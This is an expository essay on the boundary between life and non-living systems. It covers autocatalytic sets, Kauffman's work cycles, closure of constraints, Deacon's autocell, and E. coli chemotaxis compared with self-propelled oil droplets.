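The method ignores catalysts when it lists what the food could become, so it overlooks a difficulty in how the set begins. At first, only a and b exist. The catalyst for reaction r1 is ba and the catalyst for r2 is ab, but neither exists yet. Hordijk answers that one of the two reactions has to happen without its catalyst. This is possible because catalysts only speed up reactions that could happen anyway, but it may take a long time.

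A simple model shows what happens afterwards. Let x be the amount of ab and y the amount of ba, and suppose that the food supply is constant. Each molecule helps to make the other at rate k, and a fraction δ of each drifts away or breaks down per unit of time:

dx/dt = ky − δx and dy/dt = kx − δy, so d(x + y)/dt = (k − δ)(x + y).

If neither ab nor ba is present, neither will form unless a reaction happens without a catalyst. Once there is a little of either, the total grows exponentially if k is greater than δ and dies away if k is smaller. Since k falls when food runs short, a set that appears self-sustaining from its list of reactions can still die out in a test tube. Steel and Hordijk (2018), in *Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks*, have since extended the theory to include reaction rates.

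*Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016) mentions an argument that the need for a rare first reaction may help autocatalytic sets evolve. A large set often contains several smaller ones. If each needs its own rare reaction to start, two pools with the same food can end up with different chemistry, which would give natural selection variation to act on.

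#### How much catalysis do they need?

*Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity* (2013) reports that autocatalytic sets are very likely to exist in the binary polymer model, where the molecules are strings built from a two-letter alphabet that can join or split. With strings of up to ten letters, the model has 2,046 molecules and 16,388 ways of joining two of them. Researchers randomly assign which molecules catalyse which reactions.

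Kauffman originally gave every molecule the same fixed chance of catalysing any reaction. Critics objected that the number of reactions grows exponentially with the length of the strings, so each molecule in a large system would have to catalyse implausibly many. Elchanan Mossel and Steel proved in 2005 that the average number of reactions each molecule catalyses need only grow in proportion to the maximum string length. Hordijk and Steel found that between one and two reactions per molecule were enough in computer simulations with strings of up to about 20 letters. For strings of up to ten letters, this means that a given molecule has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of catalysing a given reaction.

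These results make autocatalytic sets much less improbable than they first seem. But they assume that catalysis is distributed at random, and it is hard to know whether short chains on the early Earth were good enough catalysts.

Chemists have built small sets. In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce made two RNA enzymes that behave almost exactly like ab and ba, since each joins two pieces of RNA into a copy of the other. The amounts doubled about once an hour for as long as the researchers supplied new pieces. In 2004 Gonen Ashkenasy and colleagues reported a network of nine peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, with 25 catalytic links between them. In 2012 Nilesh Vaidya and colleagues mixed fragments of an RNA enzyme and found that a network of three cooperating types grew faster than types that assembled only themselves.

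Living cells contain much larger sets. In 2015, Filipa Sousa and colleagues found an autocatalytic set of 1,787 reactions in the metabolism of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, about 98 percent of the network they examined. Joana Xavier and colleagues (2020) looked for sets that could run on simpler catalysts in two microbes that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. They found a set of 394 reactions in one and 209 in the other. These results come from analyses of databases, and nobody has shown that the same reactions would keep going outside a cell.

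#### Flames are autocatalytic too

When hydrogen burns, a single free hydrogen atom can start a chain of reactions whose overall result is

H + O₂ + 3H₂ → 3H + 2H₂O.

One free atom has become three, and each can start the chain again. A flame therefore makes more of what keeps it burning. It also needs a rare event to begin, usually a spark. A hurricane has a similar feedback, though it isn't a chemical reaction. Its winds increase evaporation from the sea, and the vapour releases heat as it condenses, which strengthens the winds.

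A bacterium and a fire both produce more of their own causes, so that property does not distinguish them. One difference is that an autocatalytic set can pass on its composition. A sample of a set that contains the molecules ab and ba will produce more ab and ba, while a sample of another set may produce different molecules from the same food. A candle lit with a match burns like any other candle, regardless of what the match was made of.

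### Work and the things that channel it

Kauffman later decided that autocatalysis was not enough for agency. In *Molecular autonomous agents* (2003), he defines an autonomous agent, a system that can act on its own behalf, as one that reproduces itself and performs at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

The standard example of a work cycle is the Carnot engine, an idealised cylinder of gas with a piston. The gas expands and pushes the piston out when the cylinder touches something hot. When the cylinder is then moved to something cold, the gas can be compressed with less work than it did while expanding, and the cycle can start again. The gas expands by itself, but it doesn't compress by itself. Kauffman adds a handle to the usual diagram to show that something has to move the cylinder between the hot and cold bodies at the right moments, as gears do in a real engine.

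The work an expanding gas can do depends on its container as well as on the gas. One mole of an ideal gas at 300 kelvin (27 °C) does no work if it doubles its volume by rushing into an empty box. If it instead expands slowly to the same volume by pushing a piston along a cylinder, while something keeps its temperature constant, it can do about 1,700 joules of work, enough to raise a 10-kilogram weight by 17 metres. Kauffman adopts the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as the constrained release of energy. The cylinder is a constraint because it leaves the gas only one direction to push.

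He then asks where the constraints come from. Someone had to do work to make the cylinder and fit the piston. It takes constraints to do work, and it usually takes work to make constraints. In an engine, a factory breaks into this circle from outside, but a cell goes round it by itself. Kauffman gives a simplified example:

1. A cell does work to make lipids, fatty molecules that settle into a membrane.
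2. Two other molecules, A and B, could react with each other in three different ways. The cell does work to build an enzyme that speeds up only one of these reactions, which produces C and D.
3. A molecule of D drifts to a channel in the membrane and opens it, and ions flow in.
4. The flow of ions can drive more work, including the building of more constraints.

If this continues long enough, the cell builds a rough copy of itself. Kauffman also admits that some constraints form without work, which could allow the circle to start. For example, lipids in water can close into hollow spheres on their own, because they have less energy that way.

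#### A molecular agent on paper

Kauffman describes a hypothetical agent much simpler than a cell. It contains a six-letter strand of DNA, CCGCGG, and two three-letter pieces, CCG and CGG. The long strand lines up the two pieces and helps them join. Because of how DNA letters pair, the result is another CCGCGG. The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski had already made a self-copying strand of six letters in 1986.

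Left to itself, this reaction would stop at equilibrium, with some strands joined and some apart. Kauffman therefore connects it to the splitting of pyrophosphate, a molecule made of two phosphates. The splitting releases energy, which drives the copying further, and light supplies the energy to rebuild the pyrophosphate. Copying and rebuilding have to take turns, so he adds two controls. Free phosphate speeds up the copying, and intact pyrophosphate slows its own rebuilding. He and his colleagues wrote equations for the system and reported that it behaved as intended.

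Kauffman wrote in 2003 that chemists had made self-copying molecules and molecular motors but had not combined them in one system. Guillermo Monreal Santiago and colleagues came closer in 2020 with self-copying molecules that pick up a dye. In light, the dye helps make the building blocks the molecules use to copy themselves. But the light only speeds up a reaction that is already energetically favorable, so this is not the kind of work cycle Kauffman had in mind.

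#### Kauffman and Clayton's five conditions

*Propagating Organization* (Kauffman, Logan and colleagues, 2006) describes how Kauffman and the philosopher Philip Clayton made the definition more demanding that same year. A minimal agent must also have a boundary, the ability to distinguish food from poison, and at least one choice of action, such as whether to approach something. The definition then has five conditions, which flames and hurricanes meet in different ways.

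| Condition | Built from non-living parts? | Flame | Hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reproduces by autocatalysis | Yes, from pieces that chemists supply | It spreads, but copies no structure | No |
| It performs a work cycle | Yes, in molecular motors, but not together with the other four | No | Yes |
| It builds a boundary around itself | In part: membranes form by themselves, usually from lipids that chemists supply | No | No |
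| It uses work to build constraints that channel more work | No, only living cells clearly do this | No | Arguably |
| It has evolved to act differently towards food and poison | No, only living things do this | No | No |

The hurricane meets the criteria surprisingly well. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel showed in the 1980s that it resembles a Carnot engine. Air takes up heat from the sea at about 300 kelvin, expands as it rises, gives off heat at about 200 kelvin high in the atmosphere, and sinks again. The circulation also channels the air that maintains it, which is why the fourth answer is "arguably". But a hurricane has no offspring, and it does not avoid cold water, which weakens it.

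Kauffman and colleagues believe that systems of this kind are the simplest to which words such as "in order to" properly apply. The list has two weaknesses. Reproduction seems the wrong requirement, because a mule cannot reproduce but looks for food as purposefully as a horse does. Although its cells reproduce, the purposeful behaviour belongs to the whole mule. The fifth condition also uses agent words, since it mentions food, poison and choice. One could try to remove them, for example by defining food as whatever helps the system keep going, but then the condition relies on the idea of a system that keeps itself going, which needs its own definition.

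Kauffman acknowledges that he gets from facts to values by definition, and that definitions are neither true nor false, only useful or useless. His definition of an agent therefore specifies which physical systems he would call agents, but doesn't explain why such a system should count as having something at stake.

### Closure of constraints

In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015), the mathematician Maël Montévil and the philosopher Matteo Mossio build on Kauffman's circle of work and constraints, but do not require reproduction. They distinguish processes from constraints. Processes are all the changes in a system, such as reactions and flows. A constraint affects a process but remains unaffected by it while the process lasts.

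Whether something counts as a constraint depends partly on the length of time considered. An enzyme might take a thousandth of a second to catalyze a reaction and last ten hours, so it could catalyze the reaction 36 million times before breaking down. The enzyme is a constraint on the timescale of a single reaction, but over several days other processes make and destroy it.

Most constraints owe nothing to the processes they affect. Montévil and Mossio use the example of an inclined plane, which guides a ball that rolls down it, though the rolling does nothing to produce or maintain the plane. In an organism, constraints depend on one another. A set of constraints has closure if each of them needs at least one other to maintain it, and helps to maintain at least one other. Here is a loop in an imaginary cell with only three constraints:

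| Constraint | What it does | What this maintains |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Speeds up the reaction that makes lipids | The membrane |
| Membrane | Stops pieces of protein from drifting away before they can join into pores | The pore |
| Pore | Lets in the amino acids that go into new enzymes | The enzyme |

Suppose something destroys all the pores. Amino acids stop coming in, so the cell can't replace its enzymes as they wear out. It then makes no new lipids, so the membrane develops holes, and the pieces that could have formed new pores drift away. Each part lasts for a while without the others, but not indefinitely.

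The cell also constantly takes in matter and energy. Montévil and Mossio stress that closure applies only to constraints, not to these flows. If the cell sits on a rock that shelters it from the current, the rock is a constraint it depends on, but the cell does nothing to maintain it, so the rock is not part of the loop. Closure therefore gives a way to decide where an organism ends without simply drawing a line around it.

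Closure also distinguishes organisms from machines such as the heater. Montévil and Mossio point out that a computer's parts stay intact when someone takes it apart, whereas a cell's parts last only because the cell keeps replacing them.

Closure requires more than a circle of causes. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, but at each stage the water itself turns into the next thing. The cloud does not stay unchanged while it channels the formation of rain, as a constraint would. Mossio and Bich (2017) hold that a system needs circular causation to have purposes of its own, but that the circle must also consist of constraints. Whether closure gives a system goals is a separate question.

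#### Does closure exclude too little?

Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) claim that closure crucially distinguishes living systems from other natural systems. But the reactions r1 and r2 appear to have closure already. The molecule ab affects the reaction that makes ba and comes out unchanged, so it is a constraint on that reaction, and ba is likewise a constraint on the reaction that makes ab. Each molecule maintains the other, as the definition requires, and Lincoln and Joyce's two RNA enzymes do the same in a test tube. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected for several years that closure occurs in many simple things that are plainly not alive.

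In their 2015 paper, Montévil and Mossio explicitly leave open whether closure is necessary and sufficient for being a biological system, and whether some complex chemical systems might have it. A defender could reasonably accept that a pair of RNA enzymes has a very simple form of closure, and add that organisms have much more of it. But on that view, closure alone does not mark the beginning of life, let alone of agency.

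A flame is easier to exclude than a hurricane. Its hot gases draw in fresh air, which keeps it burning, but it has no lasting parts that do different jobs and rebuild one another. A hurricane's wind pattern persists as individual parcels of air pass through it, so it counts as a constraint on the air, and the air maintains it. If the pattern is a single constraint, there is no closure, which requires at least two constraints that depend on each other. But one could instead count the wall of cloud around the eye, the low pressure at the centre and the winds near the sea as separate constraints that maintain one another. Whether a hurricane has closure therefore depends on how one counts its constraints. This is less of a problem for a cell, because its membrane and its enzymes consist of different molecules and a biologist can remove one without touching the other.

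López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree that persistence is too weak a test, since flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all display stable or recurrent behaviour. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints. They reserve "agency" for systems that also adjust how they interact with their surroundings in anticipation of what may happen, so even perfect closure would not make a system an agent.

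### Deacon's autocell

One way to try to settle whether molecules can form a system that maintains itself is to build a simple cell. Laboratories have combined several of the ingredients. In 2011 Kensuke Kurihara and colleagues made membrane bubbles that contained DNA and copied the DNA inside them. When they then added material for more membrane, the bubbles grew and divided, and the DNA ended up in the new bubbles. But the copying relied on an enzyme from living organisms, and the researchers changed the temperature to drive each round of copying. According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

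The social scientist Jeremy Sherman and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon make a more general criticism of such work in *Teleology for the Perplexed* (2007). They compare it to a forgetful watchmaker who takes a watch apart, later finds the pieces, and marvels that they fit together so well. Parts from living cells fit together because evolution shaped them to, so assembling them does not explain how such parts first came to work together.

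This is a good objection to treating these experiments as models of the origin of life. It matters less for the claim that a whole has no goals if its parts have none. Enzymes have no goals wherever they come from, so if a cell assembled from them acted for goals, the claim would be false.

To avoid the watchmaker's mistake, Deacon designed a system that needs no parts from living things. He called it the autocell and later renamed it the autogen. It combines two kinds of process that happen without life. One is an autocatalytic set, and the other is self-assembly, in which molecules of a suitable shape stick together in a regular structure, as they do in crystals and virus shells.

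Each process has a weakness. Sherman and Deacon point out that nothing holds the members of an autocatalytic set together, so they use up the raw material around them and drift apart. In the equation for ab and ba, k falls and δ does not. Self-assembly stops when there are no more molecules to add. Deacon's idea was to let the autocatalytic set produce, as a by-product, the molecules that assemble into a hollow shell:

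1. The catalysts make more of one another and also make shell molecules.
2. The shell molecules are most common near the catalysts, so shells tend to form around them.
3. A closed shell keeps out raw material, and the reactions inside soon stop. The catalysts can no longer drift apart.
4. Sooner or later, a collision breaks the shell open. If there is raw material nearby, the reactions start again and produce one or more new shells.

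Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, describe such a system as linking two processes that would each stop if left alone. Some shells will trap a slightly different mixture of molecules, and if that mixture rebuilds its shell more reliably, it will leave more descendants. Sherman and Deacon conclude that autocells could undergo a primitive kind of natural selection without DNA.

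#### The difference from a flame

An autocell needs no flow of energy while it is closed, and it can start again when it breaks open in the right place. Sherman and Deacon regard this as the important difference between autocells and other self-organising systems. A flame goes out when it runs out of fuel, and more fuel will not relight it without another spark. A hurricane similarly weakens when it moves over land.

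A stone can persist without energy, as an autocell does. A match is more like an autocell, because it can lie in a drawer for years and then start a flame. But a burning match does not make new match heads, whereas an open autocell makes the shells and catalysts for the next round. No stone, match, flame or hurricane can both persist without energy and rebuild itself, so of all the proposals, the autocell proposal most clearly separates these things from living ones.

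The autocell leaves out much of what living things do, and Sherman and Deacon do not claim that it is alive. Organisms, apart from spores and other dormant forms, maintain themselves by staying active, whereas an autocell lasts by becoming inactive. It also cannot capture energy to drive reactions that would not happen on their own, so it would not meet Kauffman's requirement of a work cycle.

#### A simulated autocell

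Leijnen, Heskes and Deacon, in *Exploring Constraint*, tested the idea in a computer simulation. They placed 1,000 particles of types A, B, D and E at random on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. When particles met on a square, they could react as follows:

- A + B → C, with F as the catalyst;
- D + E → F + G, with C as the catalyst.

C and F therefore depend on each other, as ab and ba do. G particles stick together in crystals, which can trap C and F and release them when a piece breaks off.

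After 1,000 steps, the researchers made the crystals more fragile. In one version of the experiment, the chance that a crystal of ten particles would lose one in a given step rose from about 0.1 percent to 28 percent. For comparison, they ran a second simulation in which new G particles appeared at the same rate but in random places, with no catalysts to trap. At this level of fragility, the crystals in the second simulation largely fell apart, while those in the full system held together much better. The full system also fell apart when the crystals became even more fragile, and the crystals without catalysts were more tightly clustered when fragility did not change.

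In a further experiment, Leijnen and colleagues used five kinds of crystal, each with a different capacity for holding catalysts. They measured how evenly the crystals were spread over the five kinds, on a scale where 1 means perfectly evenly. The result was 0.995 without catalysts and 0.649 in the full system. Some kinds had become much more common than others in the full system, although capacity had no direct effect on how easily a crystal broke.

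These results support the logic of Deacon's proposal that two processes that protect each other in this way can together survive conditions that one alone would not. They are weak evidence about real molecules, because the program leaves out heat and energy and assumes that crystals of G can trap the right catalysts. The program also avoids running out of raw material. F breaks down into D and E, which can react again to give F and another G, so the same particles can produce shell material forever. In a real solution, each new shell molecule would have to be made from existing material.

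Leijnen and colleagues call the autogen a theoretical proposition that experiments have yet to confirm. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, argue that the model already provides a proof of principle because it is detailed enough for someone to build. The model does show that one can describe such a system without using agent words or contradicting known chemistry. But finding molecules that do all these jobs at once may be the hardest part, and a description cannot show that such molecules exist.

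An autocell would also have no influence over when it opens. Sherman and Deacon admit that it does not respond to its environment and that its shell breaks by chance. If no raw material is nearby when the shell breaks, the catalysts drift away and the autocell is lost, even if there is plenty a short distance away.

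## How a bacterium acts

An autocell opens wherever it is, but a bacterium can swim to a place with more food. Biologists call this movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis. They understand it best in *Escherichia coli*, a rod-shaped gut bacterium about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, in which they know what nearly every molecule involved does.

### From receptor to flagellum

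*E. coli* swims with flagella, each turned by its own rotary motor. *Bacterial chemotaxis* (2015) gives a figure of five to eight motors per cell. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and the cell swims in a nearly straight line, which biologists call a run. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it facing in a more or less random new direction. The cell cannot steer and can change only how long it runs before the next tumble.

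Suppose the cell swims into water with more aspartate, an amino acid that attracts it:

1. Aspartate molecules bind to receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. This makes CheA less active. CheA is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules, and it sits next to the receptors.
3. CheA now passes fewer phosphates to a small protein called CheY. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing them, so the amount of CheY that carries a phosphate soon falls.
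4. CheY with a phosphate drifts through the cell and makes any motor it binds to more likely to turn clockwise. As there is now less of it, the motors go on turning counterclockwise and the run lasts longer.
5. Meanwhile, the enzyme CheR keeps attaching methyl groups (one carbon atom and three hydrogen atoms) to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. The enzyme CheB removes methyl groups, but mainly from receptors whose CheA is active. While CheA is less active, methyl groups therefore build up, and within seconds its activity returns to the earlier level although the aspartate is still there.

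A drop in aspartate has the opposite effect at each step.

The slow last step gives the cell a short memory. The amount of aspartate bound to the receptors depends on the current concentration, while the number of methyl groups depends on the concentration a few seconds ago. CheA's activity depends on both, so it varies with whether the concentration has been rising or falling. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg attached cells to glass, gave them brief pulses of attractant, and found that the cells in effect compared the average concentration over the past second with the average over the three seconds before that.

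The table gives typical values. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured the last two in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* and took CheA's response time from earlier work.

| Quantity | Typical value |
|---|---|
| Swimming speed during a run | 20 micrometres per second |
| Length of a run | 1 second |
| Length of a tumble | 0.1 seconds |
| Time for CheA to respond | 0.05 seconds |
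| Time for the methyl groups to restore CheA's activity | 10 seconds |
| Drift up a gradient of 10 to 40 percent per millimetre | 0.4 to 1.7 micrometres per second |

### Drifting up without a sense of direction

To see why longer runs are enough, imagine a bacterium in a tube so narrow that it can swim only up or down the gradient. After each tumble it is equally likely to go either way. If its runs last 1.1 seconds on average when it is going up and 0.9 seconds when it is going down, then an average pair of runs takes it 22 micrometres up and 18 micrometres down. With two tumbles, the pair takes 2.2 seconds, so the bacterium drifts upwards at about 1.8 micrometres per second. (In open water the drift would be slower, because most runs go partly sideways.)

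None of the molecules represents the direction "up the gradient". A receptor has aspartate on it or not, CheY has a phosphate or not, and a motor turns one way or the other. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland quickly mixed bacteria into solutions that were the same throughout, and showed that the cells respond to change over time. After a sudden rise in attractant the cells swam without tumbling, although no direction was better than any other. Longer runs take a cell up a gradient only because, in still water, the concentration around it rises when it swims that way.

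Comparing concentrations over time also works better than comparing them at the two ends of the cell. In a gradient of 40 percent per millimetre, the concentration differs by less than 0.1 percent between the ends, but it can change by 0.8 percent during a one-second run.

Bacteria that behave like this show persistence and plasticity. They drift towards the attractant from any side, and knocking them off course only delays them. But the pattern is less strict than in Fulda's cheetah example. If the aspartate had been on the other side of the bacterium, it would only have been *more likely* to tumble soon. Claims about what the bacterium would have done to reach its goal must therefore be about probabilities, and no single run shows that it has a goal.

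### Exact adaptation

After a rise in aspartate, a bacterium tumbles less often for a while, then returns to the frequency it had before the rise. Biologists call this exact adaptation. Without it, CheA would stay less active for as long as there was aspartate, so a bacterium in a rich place would hardly ever tumble, and a further rise could make little difference to it. Exact adaptation was puzzling because it seemed to require several reaction rates to match precisely.

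In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a mechanism that needs no such match. In simplified form, let A be the share of CheA that is active and m the average number of methyl groups per receptor. Suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate R and that CheB removes them only from active receptors, at the rate BA. Then

dm/dt = R − BA,

and m stops changing only when A = R/B. The formula does not mention aspartate, so the aspartate level cannot affect where the activity settles. With R = 1 and B = 4, the resting activity is 0.25. If added aspartate lowers it to 0.05, CheR adds methyl groups five times as fast as CheB removes them, until the activity is back at 0.25. This is integral feedback, as in the heater that held a room at exactly 20 degrees, with the methyl groups as the running total of past errors.

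Barkai and Leibler simulated a more detailed version. Changing any one rate constant by several orders of magnitude had little effect on the precision of adaptation, but it did change how long adaptation took.

Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in living cells in 1999. They varied the amount of CheR from about half to about 50 times the normal level and counted tumbles before and after adding a large dose of aspartate. The resting frequency of tumbling and the time the cells took to adapt both changed greatly with the amount of CheR. But whatever the amount, tumbling returned to the frequency it had had before the aspartate, to within the error of measurement. The formula explains why. Doubling R to 2 doubles the resting activity to 0.5, but it is still the same with and without aspartate. (Adaptation is not exact for every attractant, and large amounts of serine are an exception.)

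Finding a set point in a mechanism is not enough to tell us what goal the whole system has. We identified 20 degrees as the heater's goal because the correction stops there. By the same test, the goal of *E. coli* would be to keep its CheA activity at 0.25, but nobody thinks it swims for that purpose. The cell would restore that level just as well if it were stuck to a piece of glass. To drift towards aspartate, it also needs its flagella and the surrounding water, and this larger loop has no such set point, because the cell keeps moving towards higher concentrations over a very wide range.

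### How well the cell uses its information

Mattingly and colleagues measured, in bits, how much information a cell gets about the gradient. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A cell would need about one bit per run, or one bit per second, to detect before each tumble whether the concentration was rising.

They held cells in place, repeatedly raised and lowered the attractant by 10 percent, and used fluorescent labels on CheY and CheZ to follow the activity of CheA in 442 cells. In shallow gradients the cells obtained only about a hundredth of a bit per second. The highest possible drift speed is proportional to the square root of the information rate, so a cell with a hundredth of the information can still drift a tenth as fast. By this calculation, a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb the gradient at about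 6 percent of swimming speed. Real cells reached about two thirds of the highest speed possible with the information they obtained.

In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) found that in shallow gradients *E. coli* obtains about a hundred times less information than it could if its only source of error were the random arrival of molecules. In the steepest gradient they considered, it came within a factor of ten of this limit. Most of the loss comes from noise in the cell's own signalling. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell had calculated in 1977 how accurately a cell could measure a concentration if random arrival were the only source of error. They argued that bacteria come close to that limit, and *Bacterial chemotaxis* still described the system that way in 2015.

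One criticism of Berg and Purcell is that they wrongly assumed a cell has to judge the gradient correctly on every run. Its progress adds up over many runs, so a slight bias in the right direction is enough. Someone who takes 100 steps, each with a 51 percent chance of being forwards, will on average end up two steps ahead, but could easily end up behind the starting point by chance. After 10,000 steps the average is 200 steps ahead, and ending up behind the starting point is unlikely.

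In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) finds the study compelling but notes that it relies mainly on information theory and that detailed simulations of the biochemistry are still needed. He adds that noise may help bacteria in patchy surroundings by producing occasional very long runs. If so, the cell should not be judged by how fast it climbs a single gradient.

### An oil droplet in a maze

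Oil droplets can follow gradients with far fewer parts than a bacterium. In 2007 Martin Hanczyc and colleagues put oil containing oleic anhydride, a fatty acid compound, into alkaline water. The compound reacted with water at the surface of each droplet to form a soap.

Surface tension pulls along the boundary between oil and water, and soap weakens it. If one side of a droplet has more soap, the stronger tension on the other side drags liquid along the surface towards the side with less soap. The droplet moves the opposite way, as a swimmer moves forward by pushing water back. The flow also brings fresh oleic anhydride to the surface, so more soap forms and the droplet keeps moving. When one side of the dish was more alkaline than the other, the droplets moved towards the alkaline side.

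István Lagzi and colleagues (2010) filled a maze with alkaline solution, put a gel soaked in acid at the exit, and placed an oil droplet containing a fatty acid at the entrance. Acid spread from the exit through the channels. The droplet floated, and less of its fatty acid turned into soap on the side nearer the acid. The surface of the water therefore pulled harder on that side, and the droplet took the shortest route to the exit. Nothing in it had to work out this route, because the acid's concentration changed most steeply along it.

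These droplets reach the same end from different starting points and, unlike a marble in a bowl, supply the energy for their own motion. Desmond and Huneman reported that some researchers count such droplets as agents, which is understandable.

The chemicals that guide a droplet also produce the forces that move it, but in *E. coli* the protein CheY connects the receptors to motors that run on a separate supply of energy. *E. coli* can therefore respond in opposite ways to two chemicals that act on the same receptor. For example, aspartate attracts the cell and metal ions repel it, both through the receptor Tar (Desmond, 2023, *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*). But a robot lawnmower also has a separate sensor and motor, and it has no goal of its own, so this separation cannot be what gives the cell one.

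### Boundary, source and norm

Barandiaran's three conditions for agency (boundary, source and norm) come from *Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper he wrote with Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. In that paper, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity and regulate its exchanges with them according to a norm, so that what it does can succeed or fail.

| Condition | *E. coli* | Oil droplet |
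|---|---|---|
| Marks itself off from its surroundings | Yes: it builds and repairs its own membrane | Barely: it has a surface only because oil and water do not mix |
| Is a source of its activity | Yes: it powers its motors and changes how often it tumbles | In part: it supplies the energy, but the gradient sets the direction |
| Regulates its exchanges by a norm | Yes, if swimming towards attractants counts as serving its survival | No: it moves the same way whether or not this helps it last |

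The second row is less clear than it looks, because the gradient also guides the bacterium. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) connect agency with control from inside the system. In earlier work, they treated a food gradient as a large outside structure that directs the bacterium swimming in it. On that view, chemotaxis is goal-directed but not a particularly good example of agency. One can reply that the same gradient affects a cell differently depending on its methyl groups, which record where the cell has been. But a droplet's history also matters, because its fuel runs out and its waste collects around it.

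The third condition separates the two more clearly. Hanczyc's droplets do not rebuild anything they have lost, and they do not change their behavior to avoid running out of fuel. They also lack the closure of constraints by which a cell maintains its parts. Someone could argue that they meet the condition because moving leaves their waste behind and brings fresh fuel to the surface, which keeps the reaction going. But this sustains only their movement, and only for a while, because it uses up the fuel sooner.

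Whether *E. coli* itself meets the third condition depends on how closely its swimming is connected to what it needs. In experiments by Mattingly and colleagues in 2021, the cells swam towards a modified form of aspartate that they cannot use as food.

### Responding to how the metabolism is doing

The biologist Julius Adler had argued in 1969 that such cases are the rule. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores some that it can. Some mutants can still metabolise a chemical but no longer swim towards it. Adler concluded that the cell responds to what binds to its receptors, whether or not doing so benefits it. If he was right, the state of the cell's metabolism has no immediate effect on how it swims, although the cell makes its own receptors and flagella.

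Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, describe evidence that metabolism can also affect what bacteria swim towards. Adler had found that *E. coli* is not attracted to glycerol, which it metabolises readily, but later researchers found that similar amounts do attract it. *E. coli* also has to use oxygen in order to swim towards it. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the cells from swimming towards that attractant but not towards others.

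Egbert and colleagues then simulated a bacterium with no receptors. Inside it, a catalyst uses a material and a source of energy to make more of itself, and the catalyst gradually breaks down. The more catalyst there is, the more likely the cell is to tumble. The cell therefore keeps running when its metabolism is doing badly, and tumbles so often when it is doing well that it stays where it is. It wanders until it reaches a good place and stops there, rather than climbing gradients as *E. coli* does.

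They placed 100 such cells on a square with various chemicals:

- The cells gathered where both resources were plentiful. If a second pair of usable resources was available everywhere, they mostly stayed where they were.
- With a different resource pair in each of two corners, cells collected in both. After a chemical blocked the use of one pair, they left that corner but still gathered in the other.
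- They moved away from a substance that poisoned their metabolism, although they had no sensor for it.
- In one environment a resource attracted only those cells that had already picked up another ingredient elsewhere.

The researchers point out that a cell like this could respond appropriately to a chemical that neither it nor any ancestor had met, because it responds only to the chemical's effect on its metabolism. They imagine two substances that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. The model cell would stay where it found both and move away from either one alone. A cell that relied on receptors would need special machinery to do the same.

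This makes the third condition easier to apply. When an obstacle to its metabolism appears, the model cell changes its behaviour in ways that tend to keep the metabolism going. But the researchers chose how the catalyst affects tumbling. If more catalyst made tumbling *less* likely, the cells would leave good places and linger in bad ones. Egbert and colleagues also say that a much simpler reaction, in which nothing makes more of itself, would produce much of the same behaviour. So the cells' movement is not evidence that they maintain themselves, and the claim that self-maintenance gives them a norm needs a separate argument.

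They describe the model as a proof of concept rather than an account of real bacteria. It ignores, for instance, the energy used in swimming. Fumarate may be a real counterpart to the model's mechanism. It is a product of ordinary metabolism that acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, but in 2010 nobody had tested whether it guides bacteria in this way. In further simulations, Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that simple cells that respond only to their metabolism, or only to their surroundings, fail to prolong their survival in some situations. A simple switch between the two responses could combine them effectively, and *E. coli* shows signs of using both.

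### Is it deliberating, or is it only a mechanism?

Desmond doubts that pursuing a goal makes something an agent. Selection can build a mechanism that pursues a goal, and he thinks the mechanism then explains the organism's behaviour, so we don't need to cite the whole organism as the cause. He suggests that agency is a form of deliberation in which an organism weighs several goals and settles an outcome that was not settled beforehand.

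In Desmond's example, a gazelle is feeding when a lion approaches. Selection has given the gazelle tendencies to eat and to flee, and at a certain distance from the lion neither prevails. The gazelle may then move a little way off and watch the lion. Desmond compares such a decision to symmetry breaking in physics. When a piece of iron cools below a certain temperature, each small region becomes magnetised in some direction, although the laws of physics favour no particular direction. A rock balanced on an edge also breaks a symmetry when it falls, but he does not count this as deliberation because an outside force determines which way it falls.

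Desmond applies the idea to *E. coli* but doesn't conclude whether the bacterium has agency. Its receptors work in clusters, where the state of one can affect the output of the others. If the receptors receive opposing signals, the cell's motors may pause. Desmond asks whether selection has already determined what the cell does next, or whether this depends on how the receptors in that particular cell happen to be arranged. He would consider calling it agency only in the latter case.

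Mattingly and colleagues did find such differences between genetically identical cells, both in how they swim and in how their signalling responds. But this hardly shows that the cells deliberate, since two rocks also differ in ways that affect how they fall. Desmond himself excludes random choices, so a cell has not deliberated if noise in its motors ends a pause. If its receptors and their connections end the pause, that can be described as a mechanism too. His account also cannot replace goals altogether, because an organism needs at least two goals before it can weigh one against another.

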